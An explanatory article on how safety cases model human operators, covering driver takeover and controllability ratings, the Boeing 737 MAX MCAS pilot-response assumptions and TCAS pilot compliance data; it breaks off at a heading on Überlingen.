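# Modelling human operators for the safety assurance of autonomous systems

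## What a model of a human operator does in a safety argument

In safety engineering, a human model is an explicit statement, in words, numbers or code, of how a person will perceive, decide and act in a given situation. Engineers need one whenever an automated machine relies on an operator, meaning a person who supervises the machine, works beside it or takes over from it. Operators include pilots, drivers, nuclear control-room staff and factory workers who share a floor with robots. The outcome depends on the person as well as the machine, so anyone who argues that the machine is safe is also making a claim about how the person will behave.

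Suppose a car that drives itself on motorways can hold its lane for ten seconds after it stops detecting the lane markings. When it stops detecting them, it issues a takeover request, a signal for the driver to resume driving. The manufacturer argues that the car will stay in its lane because the sensors will detect the loss, the signal will sound at once, and the driver will have the car under control within ten seconds. Engineers can check the sensors and the signal on a test bench. The claim about the driver is a very simple human model. If drivers who have been reading their email need fifteen seconds, the argument fails even though every component meets its specification, because the car travels for five seconds, or 150 metres at 108 km/h, with nobody in control.

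Engineers write such arguments down in a safety case. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses the common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Verification supplies evidence that a design complies with its specification, and validation supplies evidence that the specification is right. This distinction follows the Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, a glossary from the University of York. For a human model, validation means comparing the model with real people in real situations. In the car example, engineers verify that the request comes ten seconds before the car needs help, and validate the assumption that drivers need no more than ten seconds. If that assumption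 is wrong, a team can still carry out the verification flawlessly, and the test results won't reveal the error.

Safety analysts have traditionally treated the operator as someone who catches the machine's failures. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, object that humans fail too, and that a hazard analysis has to include the ways they fail.

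### Kinds of human model

Wang and Pinto sort the models they survey, most of them from aviation, into three classes. Descriptive models put human behaviour into words and yield no numbers. Computational models run on a computer and predict how the person and machine will perform in a chosen scenario. Formal models are mathematical descriptions from which an engineer can prove that a property holds in every situation the model contains. In practice engineers draw on a more varied stock:

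| Kind of model | What it outputs | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed assumption | One stated behaviour or time limit | Aircraft certification |
| Response-time distribution | The share of people who have responded by each moment | Collision warnings, takeover requests |
| Human error probability | The chance that a person fails at a defined task under defined conditions | Nuclear control rooms |
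| Formal task model | All the action sequences that a task description allows, which software can search for harmful ones | Medical devices |
| Cognitive simulation | A predicted course of looking, remembering and deciding, with times and errors | Cockpit and air traffic control displays |
| Learned predictor | An estimate for one particular person, computed from sensor data | Drivers, people near robots |

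A fixed assumption is the easiest to write into a safety case, but it leaves out all variation between people. An assumption about how quickly pilots would react was a factor in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents. A formal task model breaks an activity down into progressively smaller actions. On its own it describes only correct performance, so researchers insert errors by hand, often from a catalogue of the observable forms that errors take. A program called a model checker then searches for any error that leads to the safety requirements being violated.

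Cognitive simulations can generate errors from their causes, so nobody has to anticipate each error. The SEEV model, for example, computes the probability that an area of a display will attract the operator's attention, based on how conspicuous the area is, how much effort it takes to look there, how often its information changes and how serious it would be to miss that information. However, Wang and Pinto found general-purpose cognitive models laborious to build, rather brittle, and harder to prove anything about than task models. Statistical models take less work but transfer poorly from one task to another. Formal models rarely handle probabilities; only one of the twelve entries in the survey's comparison does. A proof about an operator therefore usually concerns what could happen, not how often it will.

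### States that nobody can observe directly

Engineers have to infer a driver's attention from signs such as gaze, posture and response time, each of which is compatible with more than one state of mind. A camera can record where a driver's eyes point, for example, but a driver can look straight at a stationary lorry while thinking about something else. Wang and Pinto treat workload, trust and situation awareness as similar hidden states, which researchers understand in general terms but struggle to define precisely or measure.

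Workload, for example, has no agreed definition, though most researchers relate the mental resources a task demands to those the operator has available. They measure it through task performance, the operator's own ratings, or bodily signals such as heart rate and pupil response, and these measures often give conflicting results. An operator who faces a harder task may try harder, so performance holds steady while workload rises. Performance also falls when people have too little to do, because they get bored. Poor performance can therefore mean that the operator has too much to do or too little, and these problems call for opposite changes to the design.

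Situation awareness means, roughly, knowing what is going on around you and what matters in it. The usual account, from the psychologist Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the relevant things, understanding what they mean, and predicting what they will do next. *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety* (Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid, 2020) applies these levels to driving. A driver may see a cyclist and still fail to foresee that the cyclist will swerve around a parked van. Even operators with an excellent grasp of the situation sometimes decide badly. Operators' trust in automation also changes with experience. In experiments on automatic process control, temporary errors reduced people's trust in the automation even when the errors had no lasting effect on the process.

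Some critics dismiss all of these concepts as "folk" models, meaning common sense with little scientific support. Defenders cite a large body of experiments and computational models. A safety engineer doesn't have to take a side, but does have to validate two separate claims behind "the driver is attentive", one about the driver and one about how closely the measured sign tracks the driver's state.

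### Controllability, and how many people a test needs

The car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, includes a model of the human driver. The standard covers hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (the driver's ability to avoid the harm by reacting in time). The controllability classes run from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control, and they assume an attentive driver (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026, *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*). *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) also describes this driver as average, with standard training and in a suitable condition to drive.

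Engineers add the three ratings, provided none is zero, and the sum determines how strict the car's safety requirements must be. The worst case, E4 + S3 + C3, totals 10 and requires the strictest level, ASIL D, which limits hardware failures to one per hundred million operating hours. If the engineers can justify a more favourable assumption about drivers, and so a rating of C2, the sum drops to 9 and the requirements ease by one level. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* gives C3 as the general rating from automation level 3 upwards, where the car drives itself under set conditions, because the person in the seat may be unable to exert any control.

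For driverless cars, Shinde and colleagues propose rating the vehicle's fallback systems instead of the driver. The safety argument still involves people, because the researchers also want to measure how well pedestrians, cyclists and drivers of other vehicles can anticipate what the car will do.

The ratings often come from a meeting. Monkhouse and colleagues describe vehicle hazard analysis as desk work, with "energetic discussions about probable driver controllability" and large spreadsheets of assumptions. Teams that want evidence can use a test rule from an industry Code of Practice that grew out of the European RESPONSE projects. If 20 people with no prior knowledge of the test each provide a valid trial, and all 20 control the situation, the team may conclude that at least 85% of drivers would, which is sufficient for C2 under the Code.

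The rule is easy to check. Let *p* be the share of all drivers who would cope. The chance that *n* randomly chosen drivers all cope is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. Now find the value of *p* at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

*p*ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true share were any lower, a result with no failures would be even less likely, so this value is a lower bound on *p* at 95% confidence. For *n* = 20 it is 0.861. The Code's figure, rounded down slightly, is therefore correct, but it is a modest claim, because 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with nearly one driver in seven failing. One failure among the 20 would lower the bound to about 78%.

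Higher targets soon become impractical. A team needs 29 subjects without a failure to support 90%, 299 to support 99%, and 2,995 to support 99.9%. Even if exactly 99.9% of drivers can cope, a trial with 2,995 of them has a 95% chance of at least one failure, and so of not supporting the target. For the trial to pass about three times in four, 99.99% of drivers would have to be able to handle the system.

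The same arithmetic applies to test driving under ISO 21448, the companion standard for hazards that arise without any fault. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives the distance required for a test that allows no hazardous events as −ln(α) divided by the target rate, where α is the accepted chance of a wrong pass. With α at 5%, −ln(α) is almost exactly 3, so a target of one event per million kilometres requires three million kilometres without one. If an event does occur, the test has failed, and the team may not drive further to turn it into a pass, because that would raise the chance of a wrong pass above 5%. Likewise, a team running a driver trial cannot recruit ten more subjects after the nineteenth one crashes and then treat the whole group as one planned test.

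All of this holds only if the subjects are a random sample of the people who will use the car, and they rarely are. *Validation of critical maneuvers based on shared control* (2024) reports a simulator study with eight volunteers aged 25 to 48. Seven were men, and six had already used driver assistance. That is a normal sample size for trying out a new control method, but it would be very weak evidence about drivers in general. Even if all eight succeeded, the lower bound on the success rate would be only 69%, and it would apply only to similar people in a simulator. An engineer could infer almost nothing from it about a 75-year-old driving in the rain. EUCAR's *CoP ADF* (2022), the successor to the Code of Practice written for automated driving, has sections on user variability, trust and misuse, and driver monitoring.

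### How an accurate model stops being accurate

A model can make wrong predictions once the machine is in use, even if the team validated it properly on a large and representative sample.

Distribution shift is a difference between the people or conditions used to build a model and those it is later applied to. A model fitted to one group of drivers may be less accurate for another. For example, a manufacturer might measure takeover times among its own staff and then sell the car to the public. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, cite a parallel from medicine, where software that classified skin lesions outperformed clinicians on images similar to its training data but did significantly worse on images from elsewhere.

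Behavioural adaptation is a change in people's behaviour that the system itself causes. Wang and Pinto report an example called complacency, in which people miss more of an automated system's failures as it becomes more reliable. This is a problem for a safety case because improving the system may invalidate the model of its operator. A trial that gives each driver an hour with the system will not reveal the effect, because the drivers will not have had time to come to rely on the system.

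The third problem is faulty sensing of the person. The model may be right about people in general but receive wrong information about this operator. Sunglasses, for example, can hide the eyes from a cabin camera. Hawkins and colleagues, discussing how a machine recognises the limits of its operating conditions, warn that sensors also age and that their readings drift or pick up noise. Distribution shift calls for data from the new population, adaptation calls for observation over months of use, and a sensing fault calls for a check on the sensor.

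### What current York guidance asks for

Version 1.1 of SACE, from July 2026, mainly revises the stage on verification. Its treatment of operators comes in the stage on machines that leave the conditions their developers designed them for. Developers must work out which transitions between automatic and human control could be unsafe, and must define and justify a strategy that keeps the risk as low as possible. Handing over to a person is one permitted strategy. For that choice Hawkins and colleagues list five concerns:

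- whether the person can take over in time, which includes the time to understand the situation (they mention about 35 seconds for a driver to steady a car's steering);
- whether anyone can realistically monitor a machine for long periods;
- whether operators will keep their skills when they rarely use them;
- whether an operator who misreads safe behaviour might override it and make things worse;
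- whether it is always clear who is in control.

However, the list appears in a note. Notes in SACE only clarify, and requirements use the word "shall". The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Considering human/machine interactions* sets developers the broader objectives of identifying how interactions with people could cause hazards and what training those people need. But when Preston and colleagues reviewed 22 demonstration projects that the York programme had supported, they found that only one, on AI in ambulance dispatch, had used a method for studying the wider working environment the technology would enter.

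SACE also stops at deployment, leaving to other guidance the safety work that people do during operation, when drivers grow complacent and cameras age. Hawkins and colleagues do recommend that designers consider a runtime monitor, software that checks the machine's behaviour against defined limits while it operates, and they call defining those limits correctly one of the biggest challenges.

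## Boeing 737 MAX: an assumption about how pilots react

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed soon after take-off, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor triggered a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had foreseen that MCAS might activate without cause, but gave the hazard a fairly low rating because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it immediately.

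The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examined how that assumption had passed certification by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) was published before the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations had finished, and its account of the flights is based on their preliminary reports.

### What MCAS did

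The 737 MAX is derived from the 737-800, with larger engines in redesigned casings. Boeing found that the new engines and casings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. To counter this tendency, Boeing made aerodynamic changes and added MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

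MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted. If the reading from either angle-of-attack sensor passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down, then moved it back once the reading fell. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS started again. A sensor stuck at a high value could therefore cause repeated nose-down movements until the crew disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches and trimmed the aircraft by hand.

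### Four assumptions and one rating

Manufacturers list the ways in which each aircraft function could fail and rate each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. This is called a functional hazard assessment. One of the failures Boeing considered was MCAS moving the stabiliser as far as it could with no good reason. Boeing told the NTSB that it had relied on four assumptions, based on FAA guidance:

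- Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded movement and can override it by using the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Overriding it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot acts immediately to relieve any increased control forces, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised for the failure.

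The point about skill and strength is a requirement on the aircraft under FAA regulations, and engineers can check it by measuring forces. The claim that the pilot *will* act immediately is a human model. It closely matches a passage in an FAA flight test guide that defines "short-term" control forces and explains that they don't last for any significant time because the pilot will trim them away. Boeing used the same four assumptions for the flight controls of all its aircraft models.

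Boeing rated unintended MCAS operation "major" because it assumed that pilots would respond in time, so the worst effect would be a higher workload or less control of the aircraft. Under the FAA's scheme, the worse the effect of a failure, the rarer the failure has to be. Boeing therefore had to show that every system supporting MCAS met the requirements for a "major" hazard, and the same rating guided the crew procedures and training. If Boeing had assumed that some crews would respond late or wrongly, it would have had to count a crash as a possible result of the same stabiliser movement. That would have raised the rating and led to stricter requirements on the systems behind MCAS, including the sensors.

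In March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to lower speeds. Pilots evaluated the hazards again in a motion simulator, and Boeing left the rating unchanged.

### What the simulator test left out

Boeing tested its assumptions with pilots. Engineers made the simulator's stabiliser move at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would have produced. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and could feel the control column getting heavier. Boeing told the NTSB that it was interested in how pilots responded to the movement, regardless of its cause, so the engineers did not simulate a cause.

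A false high angle of attack also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produces alerts that the airspeed readings disagree and that the altitude readings disagree. Neither the simulator test nor the safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed included these warnings. The pilots in the test therefore had a single problem with an obvious remedy, while a crew in service would have several alarms at once, none of which indicated a problem with the stabiliser.

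FAA rules already required that crews be able to detect and understand alerts, even when several occur at once. But the FAA had not clearly directed manufacturers to consider multiple alerts when assuming that a pilot would respond correctly to a failure.

### Three crews, three responses

Flight recorders show how three crews dealt with the real situation. On the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the accident, the left sensor read about 20° higher than the right. The stick shaker started during take-off and continued throughout the flight. After the flaps came up, the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds. The crew countered this and several further movements with the trim switches before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain set the cutout switches, returned them to normal, and set them again when the problem came back almost immediately. The crew performed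 three checklists and finished the flight trimming by hand.

The next crew, on Lion Air flight 610, had the same sensor disagreement. They countered the first two nose-down movements and then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. When they retracted the flaps, the automatic movements resumed, occurring more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew responded to each one with nose-up trim but did not fully counter the last few. All 189 people on board died.

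In November 2018, nine days after that crash, the FAA ordered that the flight manual describe the effects of a false sensor reading and instruct crews to move the stabiliser trim switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight. Four months later, on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the left sensor's reading rose to 74.5°, about 59° above the right. The captain partly countered the first automatic movement and fully countered the second, but the aircraft remained out of trim. The crew then discussed the cutout switches, and the recorder data are consistent with the crew having used them. They still had to keep pulling on the column to hold the nose up. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the switches were no longer in the cutout position. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again and the nose went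 down. All 157 people on board died.

All three crews re-trimmed, as Boeing had assumed. None went straight to the emergency procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes using the cutout switches. Boeing had reasoned that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway, but on these flights the movement came in bursts, with pauses after the pilots trimmed. That pattern may have made the fault harder to recognise, although the NTSB emphasised the number of alerts. It concluded that on all three flights the pilots' responses differed and did not match Boeing's assumptions.

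### How quickly pilots were supposed to act

Boeing's assumption used the word "immediate", which needs a number before it can be compared with data. The FAA gives numbers for flight tests, in which test pilots respond to a deliberate malfunction only after waiting at least one second to represent recognition and then one to three seconds to represent reaction. An international panel of aviation authorities reviewed the 737 MAX certification in 2019 and found that manufacturers seemed to be using these figures to assume, in their designs, that an ordinary pilot will respond correctly within four seconds.

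*Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), by a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, sets out the panel's objection that a test pilot knows which malfunction is coming and how to respond, whereas an airline pilot on a routine flight expects nothing to go wrong. The panel found no studies that supported the FAA's figures and several that contradicted them. In FAA studies, private and other general aviation pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. A NASA study of airline pilots also found much longer times than the guidance gives, even for events the pilots expected. Yet manufacturers had to justify their assumed recognition time only if it was below one second.

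On the Ethiopian flight, the first automatic movement lasted nine seconds, and the captain began to trim about three seconds after it ended. That was about 12 seconds after the movement started, three times the four-second figure. One crew's timing is weak evidence about pilots in general, but it is consistent with the studies.

### What the NTSB asked for

The NTSB (2019) sent the FAA seven recommendations and asked for a response within 90 days.

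| Recommendation | What the FAA should do |
|---|---|
| A-19-10 | Require Boeing to consider all possible alerts wherever its 737 MAX assessments assumed immediate, correct pilot action, and to improve design, procedures or training where needed |
| A-19-11 | Require the same for all other US-certified transport aircraft |
| A-19-12 | Notify foreign regulators of A-19-11 and encourage them to consider it |
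| A-19-13 | Develop robust tools and methods for validating assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to serious failures |
| A-19-14 | Write those tools into regulations and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions that existing guidance permits |
| A-19-15 | Develop design standards for diagnostic tools that make failure indications clearer and show their priority |
| A-19-16 | Require such tools on transport aircraft |

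The call for validation tools in A-19-13 addresses a gap the FAA had long known about. In 2002 a joint FAA and industry study reported that no methods existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design, and that the qualitative methods were not "very satisfactory". The NTSB thought better methods probably existed by 2019, but certification did not require them.

The case for diagnostic tools is just as old. FAA researchers noted in 1996 that secondary warnings could make it hard for crews to identify the primary failure. After an Air France Airbus crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, French investigators concluded that the crew could not have quickly diagnosed the blocked airspeed probes from the sequence of failure messages.

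### New rules, and methods written by industry

The US Congress responded to the accidents with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Under the Act, the FAA may not certify a new airliner design unless the manufacturer has used realistic assumptions about pilot response times, based on test data, analysis or another technical method. This requirement takes effect only after the FAA issues regulations based on an expert review of those assumptions.

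The manufacturers' working group agreed that nobody had a structured method for validating assumptions about crews, but disagreed about who should write one. The NTSB had given that job to the FAA. GAMA argued that it belonged to industry, because the FAA approves a manufacturer's data and doesn't prescribe the technique used to obtain them. Manufacturers know their own systems best, but the companies whose assumptions need checking would be designing the check themselves. The two methods the group has since published are also voluntary.

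GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) describes a hazard assessment that starts from the crew's work rather than from a failed component, the usual starting point. Analysts break the work into tasks and list the errors that a trained, rested pilot could reasonably make in each, such as turning a knob the wrong way or acting too late. They rate how severe each error would be if nothing caught it, identify the features that would help the crew notice or recover from it, and then rate it again with those features taken into account. The analysis can uncover errors too rare to show up in a simulator session. It doesn't use the kind of error probabilities that nuclear analysts calculate, because its developers assume that no validated way of predicting them exists for flight crews.

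For errors made in normal conditions, the working group recommends accepting a remaining severity of "major" or less. It gives no such limit for errors made while responding to a failure, because the failure already has its own severity. The MCAS accidents belong to this second group. For such errors, manufacturers have to rely on the general FAA rule that systems must give crews the information they need to act in time and must minimise errors that create further hazards.

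The method also leaves out errors of manual flying skill, as FAA regulations do. A committee reviewing FAA certification had suggested considering these errors and recommended using airline feedback to validate safety assessments. The FAA (2022) replied that it would evaluate existing regulations, policy and industry standards.

Feedback from airlines is the only part of these proposals that could reveal a wrong assumption after an aircraft enters service. GAMA similarly recommended that airlines watch for early signs that an assumption is failing. Such monitoring is easier for frequent events such as collision alerts than for a sensor failure that most crews will never experience. For collision alerts, researchers can compare predicted pilot responses with flight records.

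### Which pilots, and how many

GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) addresses the panel's complaint about test pilots. It identifies airline pilots as the closest match to the eventual users and advises against using test pilots who helped develop the design or the test scenarios. The sample should include pilots near the minimum flight hours for the aircraft and others with more than 3,000 and, where practicable, draw on two or three cultural or language backgrounds. Training before the test shouldn't dwell on one alert, or the crews will expect it.

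The recommended number of crews is three to five, in line with European guidance, and more than three for novel or complex designs. If all five crews in a test respond correctly, the method car makers use for driver trials gives 95% confidence that at least 55% of crews would cope. If the test has only three crews and all succeed, the figure is 37%. These tests are better suited to finding design problems. A test with five crews has an 87% chance of revealing a design problem that confuses a third of all crews, but only a 23% chance if it confuses one in twenty. A test of this size might well have exposed the trouble with MCAS if the engineers had simulated the failed sensor, but it could not have shown that nearly all crews would respond correctly.

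### Twenty-five years of system failures

Accident and incident investigations provide much more evidence. *Human Factors Observations in Flightcrew Response to System Failure Events* (Perez Gago, 2025), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, analysed final investigation reports from around the world for 2000 to 2024. Crews of newer-generation aircraft responded appropriately more often. Responses to hydraulic and electrical failures had improved compared with an earlier study of 1990 to 2000, but responses to failures of instruments and navigation and of automatic flight systems were poor in both periods.

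Messages from the crew alerting system, which displays what has failed, were associated with better pilot responses to hydraulic and electrical failures, but made no substantial difference for failures in instruments and navigation, fuel or automatic flight. Perez Gago relates this to complexity. The effects of losing hydraulic pressure are fairly easy to understand, but a faulty sensor can affect several functions in ways the crew cannot readily trace. This suggests that the clearer failure indications the NTSB wanted may help least in cases like MCAS, unless they also explain how the failures are connected.

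Authorities are more likely to investigate events that went badly, so the sample probably contains too many poor responses, and these results don't give failure rates for everyday flying. This bias matters less when comparing systems, and it looks hard to defend a single assumption that pilots will act promptly and correctly in every kind of failure.

FAA policy has moved in this direction. According to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, the agency is delegating less to manufacturers and looking more closely at their assumptions about people, including pilot response times. The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2022) proposed standard criteria for safety assessments. The amended rule on crew information, which GAMA cited in 2024, requires systems to enable corrective action "in a timely manner", a phrase missing from the version the NTSB quoted in 2019. The rule does not specify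 how manufacturers should show that crews will take that action.

### A bad test or a bad design?

Some evidence suggests that the assumption was reasonable but that Boeing tested it badly. The assumption was consistent with FAA guidance, all three crews re-trimmed, and one crew landed the aircraft safely with the same fault that led to its crash on the next flight. The NTSB's call for validation tools fits this view, since it would let manufacturers keep assuming a pilot response as long as they test it under realistic conditions.

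The sensor fault and the pilots' difficulty were not independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sensor fails on one flight in 100,000 and that one crew in 1,000 mishandles a simple stabiliser runaway. Multiplying the two gives one crash in 100 million flights. If the same sensor fault also sets off alarms that raise the crews' failure rate to one in ten, the result is one crash in a million flights, a hundred times worse. Boeing's test could measure only the response to the simple runaway. A test that included the alarms would have shown a higher failure rate, but three to five crews were too few to show that the rate was low enough.

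The alternative is to design the aircraft so that a wrong response does little harm. The NTSB noted that industry experts generally accept this principle. Taken literally, it is too demanding, because airliners have pilots partly to deal with failures that designers cannot remove. Mohrmann (2026), in *Solving the brittleness problem*, focuses more on the pilots and proposes a new concept of airmanship to help crews cope with opaque and ambiguous situations. Better preparation would be useful whatever the design, but the safety argument would still depend on how crews behave under stress.

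A more practical rule is to rate each hazard first as if the crew did not respond, and then to give credit for their response only as far as the evidence supports it. By this rule, the case against the original MCAS is strong. One faulty sensor could start a sequence that ended in a crash unless the crew intervened correctly, and the evidence that they would do so came from a test without the alarms. Boeing could also change the system, and by September 2019 it had developed a software update with additional layers of protection. Where no such change is available, the manufacturer still has to rely on the pilots, so the quality of the test matters a great deal.

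## Collision warnings in the air: a pilot response model checked against flight records

Safety studies of the collision warning system on airliners rely on an assumed pilot response, as Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX did. These warnings are common enough that researchers can compare the assumption with what crews do on ordinary flights.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, calls such equipment an airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS). Most airliners carry a type called the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II). Katz (2025) lists TCAS and its successor, ACAS X, among the solutions that regulators have validated and accepted.

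TCAS sends a radio signal about once a second, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. The timing of the replies gives the distance to each aircraft and the speed at which the gap is closing. Dividing distance by closing speed gives a rough time to the closest approach. When that time drops below a threshold of 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude, and the aircraft look likely to pass too close vertically, TCAS issues a resolution advisory. This is a spoken and displayed instruction, such as to climb, descend or level off. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate by data link so that one crew goes up and the other down. TCAS reassesses every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the instruction.

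TCAS does not account for the controller's clearance or the pilots' intentions, according to *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary. On most aircraft it is also not connected to the autopilot, so the aircraft does not respond to a warning until a pilot acts.

### The standard pilot response

To choose an instruction, TCAS has to predict how the aircraft will move, and its algorithms therefore contain a model of the pilot. SKYbrary's *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* gives the figures, which come from ICAO's standards:

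| Instruction | Delay before the pilot acts | Vertical acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 seconds | 0.25 g |
| Later, ordinary | 2.5 seconds | 0.25 g |
| Later, reversing direction or increasing the rate | 2.5 seconds | 0.35 g |

A climb instruction normally calls for 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. At 0.25 g, an aircraft in level flight takes 3.1 seconds to reach that speed, so the model pilot, who responds after five seconds, reaches it 8.1 seconds after the warning. Twenty seconds after the warning, the aircraft has gained about 336 feet. If the pilot waits ten seconds instead, it has gained about 211 feet.

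### The risk ratio

Analysts measure the benefit of a collision warning system with a risk ratio, which is the probability of a collision when the system is in use divided by the probability when it is not. A ratio of 0.05 means the system removes 95% of the risk. Collisions are very rare even in simulations, so analysts usually count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

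If a share *c* of pilots comply with the instructions, the overall ratio is

*R* = *c* × *R*(comply) + (1 − *c*) × *R*(not comply)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ratio is 0.05 when pilots comply and 1 when they do not. With 80% compliance, the overall ratio is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.24, and most of the remaining risk comes from the pilots who do not comply. A flawless algorithm, which reduced the ratio to zero when pilots comply, would only lower the total to 0.20, whereas raising compliance to 90% would lower it to 0.145. The airline association IATA and the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL consider the pilots' response the most important single factor in how TCAS performs, according to *Assessment of Pilot Responses to RA*, SKYbrary's summary of their guidance.

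The formula's accuracy depends on its inputs. A pilot who manoeuvres the wrong way can make a collision more likely than it would have been without a warning, which pushes the second ratio above 1. The result will also be inaccurate if analysts use an average compliance rate and pilots are less likely to comply in the most dangerous encounters.

### What European radar recorded

When TCAS issues an instruction, the aircraft's transponder can report it to radar on the ground. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for EUROCONTROL, uses 12 months of these reports from the busy airspace of western and central Europe. The reports contained 1,256 first instructions in more than nine million flight hours, or about one every 7,000 hours. The study analyses the 1,176 that lasted at least eight seconds, leaving out one type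 because the radar messages lacked the necessary detail.

They scored the responses in two ways. Method A follows the IATA and EUROCONTROL guidance and compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed the instruction required. Method B checks whether the vertical speed has changed as much as it would have under the standard pilot response, allowing for measurement error.

| Response | Method A, after 8 s | Method A, after 12 s | Method B, after 8 s | Method B, after 12 s |
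|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | not separated | not separated | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The international federations of pilots and controllers responded to the Method A figures by warning their members, in IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, that only 38% of crews had responded correctly and that 34% had manoeuvred in the opposite direction. The 34% figure is mostly a product of the scoring. If an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS instructs the crew to level off, the model pilot waits five seconds and then slows the climb for three, so at the eight-second mark the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute. A pilot who behaves exactly as the safety studies assume would therefore fail Method A. Michalski and Drozdowski examined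 the "opposite" responses to level-off instructions and concluded that in most of them the crew had levelled off late from a high vertical speed.

Compliance with instructions to climb or descend was poor with either method. Under Method B, after eight seconds, 30% of crews were following a climb instruction and 34% were following a descend instruction, and almost a quarter showed no measurable response. Radar data from the United States give higher estimates, 41% for climb instructions and 59% for descend, but these are still far below the universal compliance in the standard model.

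The model also assumes that pilots react faster to later instructions, in 2.5 seconds. These instructions matter most because they mean that the first manoeuvre isn't working. The European data contain only 32 later instructions to climb or descend, and crews followed 10 of them under Method A. Thirty-two is too few for a reliable rate, but the result doesn't support the 2.5-second figure.

Radar updates every four seconds, so the start time of an instruction is uncertain by nearly as much as the five-second delay being tested. Onboard recordings would resolve many of the doubtful cases, but Michalski and Drozdowski generally could not get them for logistical, commercial and legal reasons.

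### Why the average compliance rate misleads

The 55% from Method B is unsuitable for the risk formula, where it would give 0.48 with the invented ratios. A weak climb still adds some separation, but the formula would treat it as no climb at all. The 55% also mixes instructions of very different urgency. About two thirds of the European instructions were to level off. These typically occur when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards its assigned altitude and another aircraft is flying 1,000 feet beyond that altitude. The crew already intends to level off, so the warning can look unnecessary. Olszta and Olson examined 36,689 instructions from five US terminal areas partly to find out whether TCAS issues nuisance warnings where normal air traffic separation is safe.

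Late responses to these warnings may do little harm. In close encounters with an instruction to stop climbing, crews whom Method A classed as flying the opposite way passed the other aircraft with more vertical room, on average, than crews who complied. For descend instructions, complying crews had more room. Under Method B, the vertical gap averaged 393 feet in the five close encounters where the crew complied and 250 feet in the nine where the crew did not respond. These samples are tiny, but a safety analyst would need separate compliance rates for each kind of instruction.

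Under Method A, only 4 of 28 crews above 29,000 feet followed a climb instruction. A common explanation is that pilots ignore climb and descend instructions because they can see the other aircraft, but then compliance should be better at high altitude, where closing speeds are higher and pilots see each other less easily. Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate the reasons, which can't be determined from the radar data.

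The standard response also applies only when the crew receives an instruction. In a 14-day sample of about 122,000 airline flights, 0.6% had TCAS in a mode that shows traffic but gives no instructions, and 1.4% had no working TCAS.

### Überlingen and the response outside the model

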